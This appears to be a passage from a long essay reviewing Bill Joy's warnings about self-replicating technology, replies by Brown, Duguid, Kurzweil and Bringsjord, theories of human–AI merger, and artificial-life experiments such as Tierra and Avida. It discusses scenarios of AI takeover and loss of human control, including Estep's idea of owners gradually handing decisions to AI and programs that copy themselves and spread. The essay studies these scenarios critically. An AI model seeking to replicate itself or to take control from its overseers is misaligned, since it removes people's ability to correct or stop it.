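Joy drew on Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, for the idea that robots would replace people. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, which the sea had separated from the placental mammals of the north for millions of years. After the Isthmus of Panama rose, the northern species, which had slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

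He expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what humans could pay. People who could not afford the necessities of life would be "squeezed out of existence", even if no robot attacked anyone or escaped from a laboratory.

Because real markets are not completely free, Moravec thought governments could delay this by taxing the robot industries and supporting people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". The marsupials had no such option, which weakens the comparison. The comparison also depends on robots buying things for themselves. While people own the robots, the profits go to the owners, and the competition would at first be between rich and poor people. Joy reports that Moravec still expected robots to succeed humanity eventually.

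### Gray goo

The most famous physical replicator in Joy's essay came from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a tiny machine that copies itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would become about 69 billion (2³⁶). The copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of chemicals long before then. Drexler also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People who followed the field called this the "gray goo" problem, and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could cause it.

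In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, published eighteen years after the book, Drexler (2004) regretted the name "grey goo". He had described a worst case because he worried that the public would be so taken with nanotechnology's benefits that it would ignore the dangers, but the worst case became what most people knew about the subject. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave out the risks, but he would have picked a duller term and described the technology earlier as a desktop factory about as mobile as a printer.

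By then Drexler had also changed his view of the engineering. With Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, he argued that factories whose parts do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. According to University of Toronto Magazine, they also argued that the chemicals found in nature are too varied for such a machine. Drexler accepted that physical law allows one, but he thought the chief danger was what people would deliberately do with powerful manufacturing in a world of economic and military rivals.

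These are good reasons to worry less about gray goo, but they apply poorly to software. Self-replicating programs, which Joy considered the mildest replicators, are by far the easiest to make. Copying a program takes almost no resources, and people have been writing programs that copy themselves for decades, some out of curiosity and some out of malice. Millions of computers also run the same operating system, so a program doesn't face the variety that a nanomachine would meet in a forest.

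### Forecasts that look only at the technology

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had recently written a book about the social side of information technology, gave the most thorough reply to Joy in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They accepted that self-replicating technologies are a serious matter but objected to the way Joy forecast the future, which they called tunnel vision. A forecaster with tunnel vision extends one technology's recent progress, treats every later step as a detail, and overlooks the ways society can slow the technology down.

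Their main example is R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1940 he predicted that uranium-235 would soon provide households with heat, light and power. He expected a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter to run the family car, though he thought most families would prefer to use their nuclear rocket. He also predicted that class, cities and nations would disappear. Langer admitted that nobody had yet worked any of this out, but called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail".

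The limits turned out to include tight budgets, military interests, public protest, regulation and opposition from gas and coal producers. Experts were still making the same kind of mistake in 1974, when some predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had only about 100 by then.

Brown and Duguid describe a more recent failed prediction about office work. Many people had expected the internet to let workers leave large organisations and work for themselves from home. But between 1994 and 1999, as Americans went online in large numbers, self-employment outside farming fell, its first decline over any five-year span since 1960.

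The examples are good ones, but Brown and Duguid selected them, so four or five failures do not show how often such forecasts fail. They also mention that forecasters rarely foresee developments like the explosive growth of the World Wide Web, which is an error in the other direction. Tunnel vision is a reason to be less sure of Joy's dates and conclusion, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

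The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought forecasters usually err the other way. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that people assume technology will keep advancing at its current pace, when it in fact advances at least exponentially, so they greatly underestimate what will be possible in the long run. His argument is partly about a different question from Brown and Duguid's. Kurzweil's best evidence concerns quantities such as computing power per dollar, while Langer's mistake was about what people would build and accept. Joy's argument depends on both kinds of forecast. Its first step is the kind Kurzweil defends, and its jump to a robot species is closer to Langer's.

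### Replicators and their surroundings

Humans also replicate themselves, and the economist Thomas Malthus worried that their numbers would outgrow the food supply. He argued that population multiplies while food production grows only by a fixed amount. If population doubles in each of eight periods, and food production grows in each by its starting amount, population reaches 2⁸ = 256 times its original size and food production 1 + 8 = 9 times. Brown and Duguid report that Malthus expected these figures by 2000, but that the world's population had grown only about sixfold. Farms had become far more productive, and families in industrial towns had fewer children.

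They also blame the forecast for causing harm. Malthus wanted to keep the poor from multiplying by making their lives harder, and his reasoning helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. Exaggerated fear of machines could likewise lead governments to treat civil liberties as optional.

However, Malthus's error offers only limited reassurance about runaway machines. He was writing about people, who could decide to have smaller families and grow more food. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without a user's help, doesn't make such decisions. Unless someone stops it, it will keep spreading until it runs out of computers.

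Brown and Duguid argue that people can stop artificial replicators, because replication always depends on surroundings. They describe a tropical seaweed that escaped from aquariums and spread across the sea floor off France and California. It flourished because the habitat suited it and had no predators, and because the native seaweeds could not organise against it. People could organise against artificial replicators, as they did against disease with sanitary codes, hand washing and the tracking of infections. These replicators should be easier to stop than seaweed, since the early ones will work only in controlled conditions. Brown and Duguid also doubt that the step from an intelligent robot to a robot species is small, and note that robotics experts polled at a conference in 2000 rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero.

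They point to genetically modified food as proof that society can restrain a technology. In the late 1990s it looked unstoppable. Then European campaigners, Indian farmers and American consumers turned against it, and regulators followed. The company behind StarLink, a modified corn, earned less than a million dollars from licensing it and was soon spending hundreds of millions on contaminated crops.

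This is strong evidence that the public can slow an industry, but weaker evidence that it can stop a replicator that is already loose, which was Joy's fear. The cost of dealing with StarLink suggests that prevention is much cheaper than cleaning up. Brown and Duguid would probably agree, because they called for new institutions to be ready before the technologies were. They also observed that a warning may prompt people to prevent the disaster, which makes the person who gave it look mistaken, and they hoped this would happen to Joy.

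### Kurzweil's case against giving up research

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the danger and wrote that he had helped to bring it to Joy's attention. In debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such machines impossible. But he objected to Joy's remedy because he thought banning a field as broad as nanotechnology would deny treatments to sick people and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban, because nanotechnology results from thousands of separate projects to make things smaller.

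Joy's partial answer was the biological weapons treaty, which shows that governments can agree to renounce a dangerous technology. He hoped to enforce a wider ban through inspections, whistleblowing and a code of conduct for scientists. But he admitted that compliance would be much harder to check for technologies with large commercial uses.

Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular designs but not the whole field. Engineers would not build physical machines that can replicate in a natural environment. They could also use the broadcast architecture, a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a machine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. In von Neumann's terms, the machine has a builder but no instruction tape, so it stops replicating if the server stops sending instructions.

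The same idea protects an AI model whose weights stay on its developer's computers, but not one whose weights somebody has stolen or published.

Kurzweil also used computer viruses as a test case. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they infected. An "immune system" of defences developed in response, and Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and communication links. He added that viruses rarely kill anyone, so people release them freely and respond to them calmly. He expected a far more intense response to a replicator that could kill on a large scale.

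He gave no source for the percentage, and an average over many small outbreaks is weak evidence of how bad the largest possible one could be. The argument about intensity also has a gap, because people built their defences against viruses by learning from one outbreak after another, and a replicator that was lethal on a large scale might give them few chances to learn.

### Does the argument fail as logic?

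Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI, attacked Joy's reasoning. He accepted that the future might be dark but argued that nobody can know this from what Joy says about AI and robots. For example, Joy and Moravec assume that a person is ultimately software that could move to another body. Bringsjord considered this a very large assumption.

In another part of the passage Joy quotes, Kaczynski argues that people might let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until society is too complex for humans to run. At that point, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Each step is possible, but that shows only that the outcome is possible, and Kaczynski gives no reason to think it likely. He also claims that nobody can guess how machines in full control would behave, which is a reason for caution but not evidence of harm.

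Bringsjord supported his argument with a robot called PERI. *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (Simon, 2020) describes how PERI could either hold or drop a ball that represented the Earth. A program written by people determined which it did. Adding a random element would make the robot unpredictable without giving it a choice. Bringsjord concluded that people should fear "not robots, but what some of us may do with robots". The philosopher John Sullins replied that upbringing and culture program humans too, so by this standard humans would not be moral agents either.

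Free will matters for deciding whom to blame, but a replicator such as gray goo or a seaweed can do harm without free will or a mind. PERI's programmers could also predict what it would do, which is not true of every program. *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* adds that Bringsjord was very sceptical that intelligent machines are possible, so his reply is less useful to someone who thinks they are. He did take harm by robots seriously. In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) expected robots to perform surgery and to operate on battlefields, where they could do impermissible harm.

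Bringsjord is right that Joy did not prove his conclusion. But Joy was mostly arguing that the danger was large enough to act on, and people can reasonably act on much less than proof.

### When society depends on the network

Brown and Duguid's claim about surroundings was easiest to accept in 2001, when they could list disconnecting from the network or shutting the computer down among a user's defences. These steps still stop a program from spreading, but hospitals, banks and power companies now rely on networks for much of their daily work, and that work would stop too.

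How much people would have to disconnect depends on the program's reproduction number, R. If copies look for new computers at random and defenders protect a share p of them, the reproduction number falls to R × (1 − p), which is below 1 when p is greater than 1 − 1/R.

| Reproduction number before the defence | Share of computers to protect |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | more than 17% |
| 2 | more than 50% |
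| 5 | more than 80% |
| 20 | more than 95% |

If defenders have a repair for the weakness that the program exploits, protecting 80 percent of computers is a nuisance. If they have none and must disconnect the machines, it means doing without most of the network. (Real networks are less random than this. Defenders who know which computers pass on the most copies can manage with fewer.)

Society's ability to limit a self-replicating program also depends on how fast it spreads. A program that doubles every hour grows from one copy to a million in about twenty hours, while one that doubles every month takes about twenty months. Regulators and consumer boycotts, which did much to slow genetically modified food, could help only in the slower case.

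Joy's side can therefore answer that people's freedom to change their environment doesn't protect them if they depend on it too much to change it. Brown and Duguid conceded in a note that rich societies had become remarkably dependent on fragile networks. Their other defence was that the network that spreads a virus also spreads the cure and brings together the people who fight it. But the two defences conflict, because people who have disconnected their computers can't download the repair, and those who stay connected to wait for it risk infection.

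Brown and Duguid's best answer is that programs still depend on people to keep their computers running. A program that brought down the network would bring itself down too, like a biological virus that kills its host, and they add in their note that a threat to computer networks is not a threat to the existence of humanity. People can also prepare by dividing networks into parts that work separately, storing repairs on offline machines and rehearsing how to run a hospital for a few days without its usual systems. These preparations make disconnection less disruptive, and so make people more willing to use it.

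I think that answer defeats Joy's argument about displacement, at least for now, but it is much weaker on loss of control. A program that spread quietly and did little damage would not destroy its surroundings, and people might tolerate it for years because removing it would cost too much. The answer on displacement would also weaken if machines could run power stations and chip factories without human help, because the copies could then outlast the people who now keep their surroundings working.

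## Whether humans and machines will merge, and what computers do to human evolution

Joy and his critics argued about machines that might displace people. Biologists have also examined a less dramatic worry, that computers could change how humans evolve. Some go much further and ask whether people and AI systems could become parts of a single evolving organism.

### Who has children

The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks considered the more modest possibility in "How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?", a review in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*. In his article about the review, published by PsyPost, he sets aside extinction and cyborgs and asks how living among AI technologies might alter natural selection on people. He compares the growing variety of these technologies to the microbes, plants and animals in a landscape.

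Computers could affect human evolution by changing how people form friendships and choose mates. Brooks uses the term "artificial intimacy" for technologies that imitate the way people make friends and form close relationships. In Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, he explains that humans have no evolved capacity for dealing with computers, so they treat a machine that talks to them much as they would treat a person. Some people might be content enough with such a companion to have fewer children. Computers could also affect evolution through their demands on attention. Brooks suggests that, in the best of several bleak outcomes, people might evolve a stronger ability to resist social media or to stay calm when they see posts meant to enrage them. Neuroscience News lists brain size and personality among the other traits that could change.

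The evidence is better for the early steps of these pathways than for the last step, genetic change. People form attachments to chatbots and lose hours to social media, but these products have existed for less than a human generation, so nobody has had time to observe a genetic response to them. A heading in Worldcrunch's version of Brooks's article describes predicting evolution as "a mug's game".

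Some arithmetic gives an idea of the likely size of the effect. Suppose that a fifth of people are strongly drawn to artificial companions and have 1.4 children each on average, while everyone else has 1.8. The overall average is 1.72. If we count each parent once per child, people drawn to companions make up 0.2 × 1.4 ÷ 1.72 = 16.3 percent of parents, which is 3.7 percentage points below their share of the population. Plant and animal breeders use a simple formula to predict what happens next:

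change per generation = h² × S

Here S is the gap between the parents and the population they come from, and h², the heritability, is roughly the fraction of the variation between individuals that parents can pass on through their genes. With a heritability of 0.3, the share of people drawn to companions would fall from 20 percent to about 18.9 percent in one generation. A more appealing companion program could double the share within a few years. If companions reduced everyone's number of children equally, S would be zero, so the population would shrink without evolving in response.

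These numbers are invented, but they show why Brooks's review puts cultural effects ahead of genetic ones in the near term. The same test applies to the prediction about smaller brains. People who store information on a phone instead of memorizing it do not thereby pass on genes for a worse memory. Brains would shrink through evolution only if people with smaller brains had more children, or if large brains stopped being an advantage and mutations that reduce brain size slowly accumulated.

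*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that its model Claude wrote a few percent of the company's new code before February 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. That increase took about a twentieth of a human generation, which lasts roughly 25 to 30 years. Even if Bostrom is right that human evolution is unusually fast at present, it is very slow by comparison.

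Rapid changes in software also make a large genetic response less likely, because selection has to favor the same traits for many generations. An app that dominates people's attention for eight years will be gone before the children born in its first year have children of their own. Only the lasting features of life with computers could have much effect on human genes.

### How two microbes became one cell

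A merger would be a much larger change, because it would alter what counts as an evolving individual. Müller and colleagues argued that evolvable AI could bring about a major evolutionary transition of its own. In the merger proposal, humans would be part of the new individual.

The usual comparison is the origin of plant and animal cells. These cells descend from two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, that once lived and divided separately. One engulfed or invaded the other, and the partnership was probably loose at first and possibly hostile. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

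Two lineages can depend on each other without becoming one individual. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains that once a transition to a new kind of individual is complete, the parts can replicate only as part of the whole, and selection acts on the whole. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* also requires more than cooperation or complexity for a change to count as a major transition. People and wheat depend on each other heavily, but they have remained separate lineages because a farmer's child can grow somebody else's wheat.

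### Devices that children inherit

Paul Rainey, who studies microbial evolution at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, thinks people and AI could meet this condition surprisingly easily. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argues that outside circumstances can make a group reproduce as a unit before its members have any ability to do so themselves. He calls this "ecological scaffolding" and illustrates it with an experiment on bacteria.

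The experimenters filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, so an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept 30 of these communities and took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, the green cells, which grew faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but when they chose the yellowest communities, the mixtures lasted.

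So selection among groups can keep two partners together even when one would otherwise outgrow the other. The experimenters were still discarding the failed groups, so the experiment did not show that the bacteria had merged. In mathematical models of longer selection, the partners evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable after the outside selection stops.

For the human version, Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. The child would inherit algorithms adapted to the parents, along with the parents' genes. These person-device pairs would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits together. Natural selection could favour pairs that worked well, and people might come to depend on their devices so completely that the law became unnecessary. Rainey notes that some families already hand down phones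 with the parents' apps and subscriptions. He expects copying from one parent to work best, by analogy with mitochondria, which would probably conflict if they came from both parents.

People also pass on hammers, and Rainey accepts that hammers affect survival and that their design evolves. He answers that a hammer, unlike an AI device, can't learn from its owner and respond immediately. That distinction is fair, but keeping the inheritance intact is a harder problem. In the same paper, Rainey says that people and the microbes in their bodies would evolve as a unit if babies received microbes only from their mothers and no others arrived later. AI devices would not meet that condition at present, because a teenager can install a different assistant, and a company can update millions of assistants overnight, wiping out differences between families. Rainey's law would have to prevent both.

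The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take roughly a thousand years. Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable", which is true of the copying rule, since a government could impose it quickly, but much less convincing for the evolution that would follow. People might learn to depend on a device within months, but the pairs could reproduce only as fast as people do. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing Rainey's paper, describes work on what such a higher-level organism would be like as more speculative than the issue's other lines of enquiry.

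### Which routes would create a new individual

Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, proposed a different picture in PNAS in 2025. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the opening of their article, in which they imagine a single AI system spread across the world's institutions. It would not replicate, but it would learn from people and shape them. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs of this in AI's influence on who finds a partner, a job or a place in education, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. Humans might eventually reproduce and supply energy while AI served as the information centre.

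This picture seems to leave out the joint inheritance that Rainey had required two years earlier. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, an article in the French journal *Comptes Rendus Biologies*, clears up the difficulty by separating three routes:

1. An AI system persists without reproducing. Its developers retrain and update it, so improvements build up in one continuing system, and people who fit in with it may leave more descendants.
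2. AI systems reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own, then form partnerships with people, much as the two microbes did. Conflicts of interest are likely, and each side would need ways to keep the other cooperative.
3. Children reliably inherit AI from their parents, as in the example of the copied devices.

A system that persists without reproducing creates no new individual, however much people depend on it. It can change which people have children, but there are no human–AI parents with human–AI offspring for selection to act on. Rainey says today's large language models broadly fit this description, so the route closest to what exists today stops short of a merger. He allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

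Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for what he calls an autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces the new component itself. His best precedent for part of this process is cancers that spread between animals. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as one animal's cells and now evolve as a separate lineage. They show that something produced inside a body can become an independent population, though in this case a parasitic one. They are less useful for explaining how AI would come to reproduce, because a tumour starts with cells that can already divide.

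Companies could provide a quicker route. They vary and compete but do not normally produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that if a portable AI system contained a company's routines, knowledge and decision-making, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit people to work with it. The market would then favour the combinations of people and AI that could be copied most reliably. This could happen far faster than human reproduction, and without any change in human genes, because the new company would hire its people instead of waiting for them to be born.

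Even if humans and machines merged in the evolutionary sense, they might not form the combined mind that many people imagine. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI pair could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to be a cognitive one. A plant, for example, is an evolutionary individual but isn't usually thought to have a mind. Kurzweil's hope that people will migrate to machine consciousness is a claim about minds, so Rainey's evolutionary argument gives it little support.

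Rainey also does not forecast that any of this will happen. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), his institute's account of the article, says that the article sets out the conditions for recognising a transition without predicting one. This position is more cautious than his 2023 one and fits the evidence better.

### Handing over decisions

People could also lose their role in making decisions without inheriting anything. Preston Estep, of the Mind First Foundation in Massachusetts, calls this "instrumental succession". He contrasts it with instrumental convergence, which in its classic form assumes an AI system with one fixed final goal. Estep argues that current language models have no such goal because they pursue whatever goals their millions of users give them.

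The model's owners still provide the protection and resources that such a goal was supposed to make it seek. They guard it against theft, stop rivals from copying it, buy chips and electricity for it, and train better versions. Estep predicts that the owners will gradually delegate this work and more of the decisions to the AI, and that control may eventually pass to it completely. He compares this to a car that learns from its driver and slowly takes over the driving, until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

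This could happen without any change in human biology and without the AI copying itself. Estep also doubts that natural selection has much effect on current AI systems, which lack the generations and deaths it normally depends on. His thesis is therefore about loss of control, and it could hold even if Boudry is right that AI remains domesticated.

Estep's main evidence is the Anthropic figure for code. It shows that engineers delegate coding to AI, but writing code is several steps away from deciding what to build, and he acknowledges that engineers still direct and review the work. His better point is that people's approval no longer means much when an AI system produces work they cannot check carefully. He adds Hendrycks's point that by then the owners may not want to switch the system off. This is a plausible way to lose control, but one company's code over fifteen months is weak evidence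 for his claim that human control of these systems is "inherently temporary".

He wants people to keep merging with AI as a hedge against extinction and irrelevance. He also suggests combining the major AI systems into one global architecture so that they stop competing. Combining them would remove a source of conflict but also a safeguard. Boudry expected people to use obedient AI systems against ones that had escaped, which would be impossible if there were only one system and it went wrong.

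Estep also uses "merger" very broadly. He counts today's language models as an early stage of it because developers train them on human writing, and he says that later hybrids need not resemble biological humans. Training models on human writing protects nobody, since a model can contain everything a person ever wrote and keep running after that person dies. If later hybrids don't resemble biological humans, what he calls merger might amount to displacement.

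### Loss or gain

The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicts that people will either merge with a non-organic system or have their brains replaced by intelligent software, according to *Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron*. He describes the result as a more powerful species, *Homo deus*. The paper itself stresses the importance of having an organic body. Hochberg, who is calmer about a merger than most, told the Max Planck Institute that it would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still led to more complex and stable forms of organisation.

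Rainey, his co-author, focuses more on who loses autonomy. In his 2026 article he warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, he argues, because the component best placed to coordinate the whole would tend to take charge, wherever it came from. In 2023 he also worried that a government or religious group could control what devices passed to children and use this to bias behaviour for its own ends.

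Some of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers can investigate whether children inherit AI systems from their parents, whether dependence on these systems becomes irreversible, and whether humans or AI make the decisions. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg find it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, and that they want people to steer it to preserve human agency.

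Wanting to keep human agency is a value judgement. If success means leaving copies, mitochondria are extremely successful, and a person could be equally successful while deciding nothing. Rainey recognises the difference between reproductive success and what people value when he discusses human societies organised like beehives, with one reproductive line and everyone else serving it. He thinks this almost impossible, but says it would be "truly horrific when viewed from the stance of currently extant humans". People raised in such a society might not find it horrific.

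*Free will as structured unpredictability* proposes a partnership in which humans form desires and initiate actions while machines interpret and optimise. The paper is unusually open about this being a value judgement, calling the division a "normative axiom" rather than a finding. Someone who accepts that axiom will count a merger that moves the choice of goals to machines as a loss, even if everyone in it is healthier and lives longer, while someone who cares mainly about health and long life may call it a gain. No discovery about evolution would show that either of them was mistaken.

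## Experiments with programs that evolve

Rainey's bacteria took 70 days to complete 35 rounds of selection. Small programs can complete as many in an hour, so researchers can observe selection in software without waiting for a real loss of control over an AI system.

The experimenter sets aside a block of computer memory and puts in a short program that copies itself. The copying sometimes goes wrong, so the offspring vary. The computer gives each program short turns of processor time, and once the memory is full, new copies fit only if old programs are deleted. Programs that copy themselves in fewer steps, or last longer, leave more descendants. This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions without anyone having to choose which programs survive.

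### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, described the best-known world of this kind in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He named it Tierra, Spanish for Earth. Its memory held 60,000 instructions. When the memory was about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Tierra also flipped one bit at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions the programs copied.

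Ray wrote a single program, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted their positions to get its length, reserved a free block of memory that size, and called a copying routine in the second half of its code. About 375 copies soon filled the memory. A generation then took roughly 300,000 instructions, and Ray's laptop ran 12 million instructions an hour, so about forty generations passed each hour.

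Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, or about ten generations. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run one another's code. If a complete program lay close enough in memory, the short one used that program's copying routine and reproduced faster than its host.

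When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a copying routine and died, and then the hosts recovered. Over longer runs, Ray found a series of further types:

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copying routine |
| First parasite | 45 | Runs the copying routine of a nearby host |
| Resistant host | 79 | Uses its own routine, and the first parasite dies out in its company |
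| Later parasite | 51 | Gets round the resistance and coexists with the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Uses its own routine, and makes any parasite that borrows it copy the hyper-parasite instead |
| Social program | 61 | Reproduces only next to similar programs, which pass control to one another |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between two social programs and seizes control as it passes |

Ray didn't design any of these relationships, and he told the University of Delaware Messenger that he had no idea Tierra would produce so many types. This is good evidence that parasitism and arms races can arise in software without intelligence. Boudry writes that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must either come from a programmer or take thousands of generations of blind selection. Tierra's parasites took far fewer generations, so exploitation can apparently evolve much sooner than a drive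 to dominate. However, the parasites had no desires, and their host already contained the code for copying, which was the difficult part.

Still, Ray's rules made the first step easy. He stopped programs from overwriting one another but let them run one another's code, which ordinary operating systems usually prevent. The parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), a sceptics' blog post about the April paper by Müller and colleagues, quotes the paper's claim that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". Tierra is good evidence for cheating and parasitism, but it would be an exaggeration to call anything in it deception or manipulation of people.

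### Avida

Tierra's first parasite succeeded by losing code. Richard Lenski, a microbiologist at Michigan State University, and his colleagues, including Ofria, wanted to know whether selection could also build something complicated. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) reports their experiments in Avida, a world similar to Tierra in which programs can earn extra processor time by performing logical operations.

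Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. A program needed only 15 of them to copy itself, and the rest did nothing. Programs ran faster if they performed any of nine logic functions. The easiest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. To perform EQU, a program had to compare two strings of 32 bits and write a 1 wherever they matched and a 0 wherever they differed, without mistakes. The runs lasted about 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's speed of reproduction.

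| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they produced more different programs, on average, than those in the first. Selection did not favour keeping the simpler functions that other populations built on. Lenski and colleagues traced one lineage step by step. Its first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any of 35 of them destroyed the ability. The mutation just before EQU appeared had more than halved the program's rate of reproduction. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, which showed that EQU in this lineage depended on a change that was harmful when it first occurred.

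These results bear on the argument about selfish AI. A dangerous ability that needs many parts is unlikely to evolve if the earlier parts bring no advantage of their own. But removing the advantage of only one or two steps probably wouldn't prevent it, because EQU evolved by other routes in about a third of those populations.

Avida falls between selective breeding and an ecosystem. Its programs copy themselves and compete for space, but the researchers chose to reward logic operations with extra processor time. They rewarded EQU, one of those operations, much as customers pay for useful AI. The experiment gives no reason to think that the same population would have evolved anything the researchers did not reward.

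### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and Lenski both began with a self-copying program written by a person. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, started without one in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a programming language with only ten commands. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program, and split it again. The programs could rewrite the memory they were stored in, so both halves could change. The researchers set no goal and gave no rewards.

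In a typical run, little happened for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Then, in some runs, a program appeared that copied itself over its partner, and its copies spread through the soup. Self-copying programs took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds, and about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. When runs lasted only 128 rounds, self-copiers took over in just three of 1,000, so the researchers concluded that they came mainly from programs rewriting one another and were seldom present at the start.

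Two members of that team later helped to revise this conclusion. The 2024 study could detect a self-copier only after it had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested individual programs by making each one copy itself onto random noise several times in a row and checking how much of the program survived. The first self-copier in the soup turned up after about 5 million tests, compared with about 29 million when they drew random programs. But the average fell to 94,000 when they drew random programs in which half the bytes, on average, were commands or one especially useful number.

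Interaction was therefore necessary for a self-copier to spread, but not an especially good way to find one. Even when the 2024 team put a working self-copier into a fresh soup, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 percent of runs, because other programs often overwrote it early on.

How easily self-copiers arise also depends on the language. In one version of a language called Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 rounds. In a language called SUBLEQ, the team saw none, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier they managed to write in it was 60 bytes long, and 25 bytes in a modified version. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random string would succeed about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. (Other strings might work too, which would improve the odds, though evidently not enough.)

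The self-copying programs that arise spontaneously in these experiments are tiny. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had already found some by random search among Lisp programs. A modern AI model occupies billions of bytes, so a working procedure for copying one is unlikely to arise by chance. If an AI agent copies itself, it will be because it can follow the steps or because somebody wrote a program that does.

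### Why the programs stay small and stay put

Safety was the first of three reasons Ray gave for running Tierra on a simulated computer. He thought that if self-copying programs evolved in the code of real machines, they might become viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. Inside the simulation they were only data, no more dangerous than a text file.

He also wanted to move Tierra to new computers, because programs written in the code of one real machine would become obsolete along with it. His third reason was that real machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change breaks a program. He therefore gave Tierra just 32 instructions and let programs find one another by matching patterns instead of exact addresses, much as molecules in a cell find one another by shape. A Tierran program would not run at all outside Tierra.

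Agüera y Arcas and colleagues came somewhat closer to a real machine by using the instruction set of the Z80, an old commercial processor. Starting from random 16-byte programs, they saw one kind of self-copier spread across the grid before a more capable kind replaced it. But they too ran everything in an emulator, and whenever a program addressed memory outside its own pair, the emulator redirected it to an address inside the pair. On an ordinary computer, many such errors would cause a crash.

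The second limit is on complexity. The University of Delaware Messenger reports that selection in Tierra often favoured simplicity, and that the smallest self-copier had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. In Ray's longest runs, the common programs stayed around 80 instructions long while the system executed hundreds of millions of instructions or more. They then jumped quite suddenly to between 400 and 800, where growth mostly stalled. One run that favoured large programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions, but a longer program does not necessarily have new abilities.

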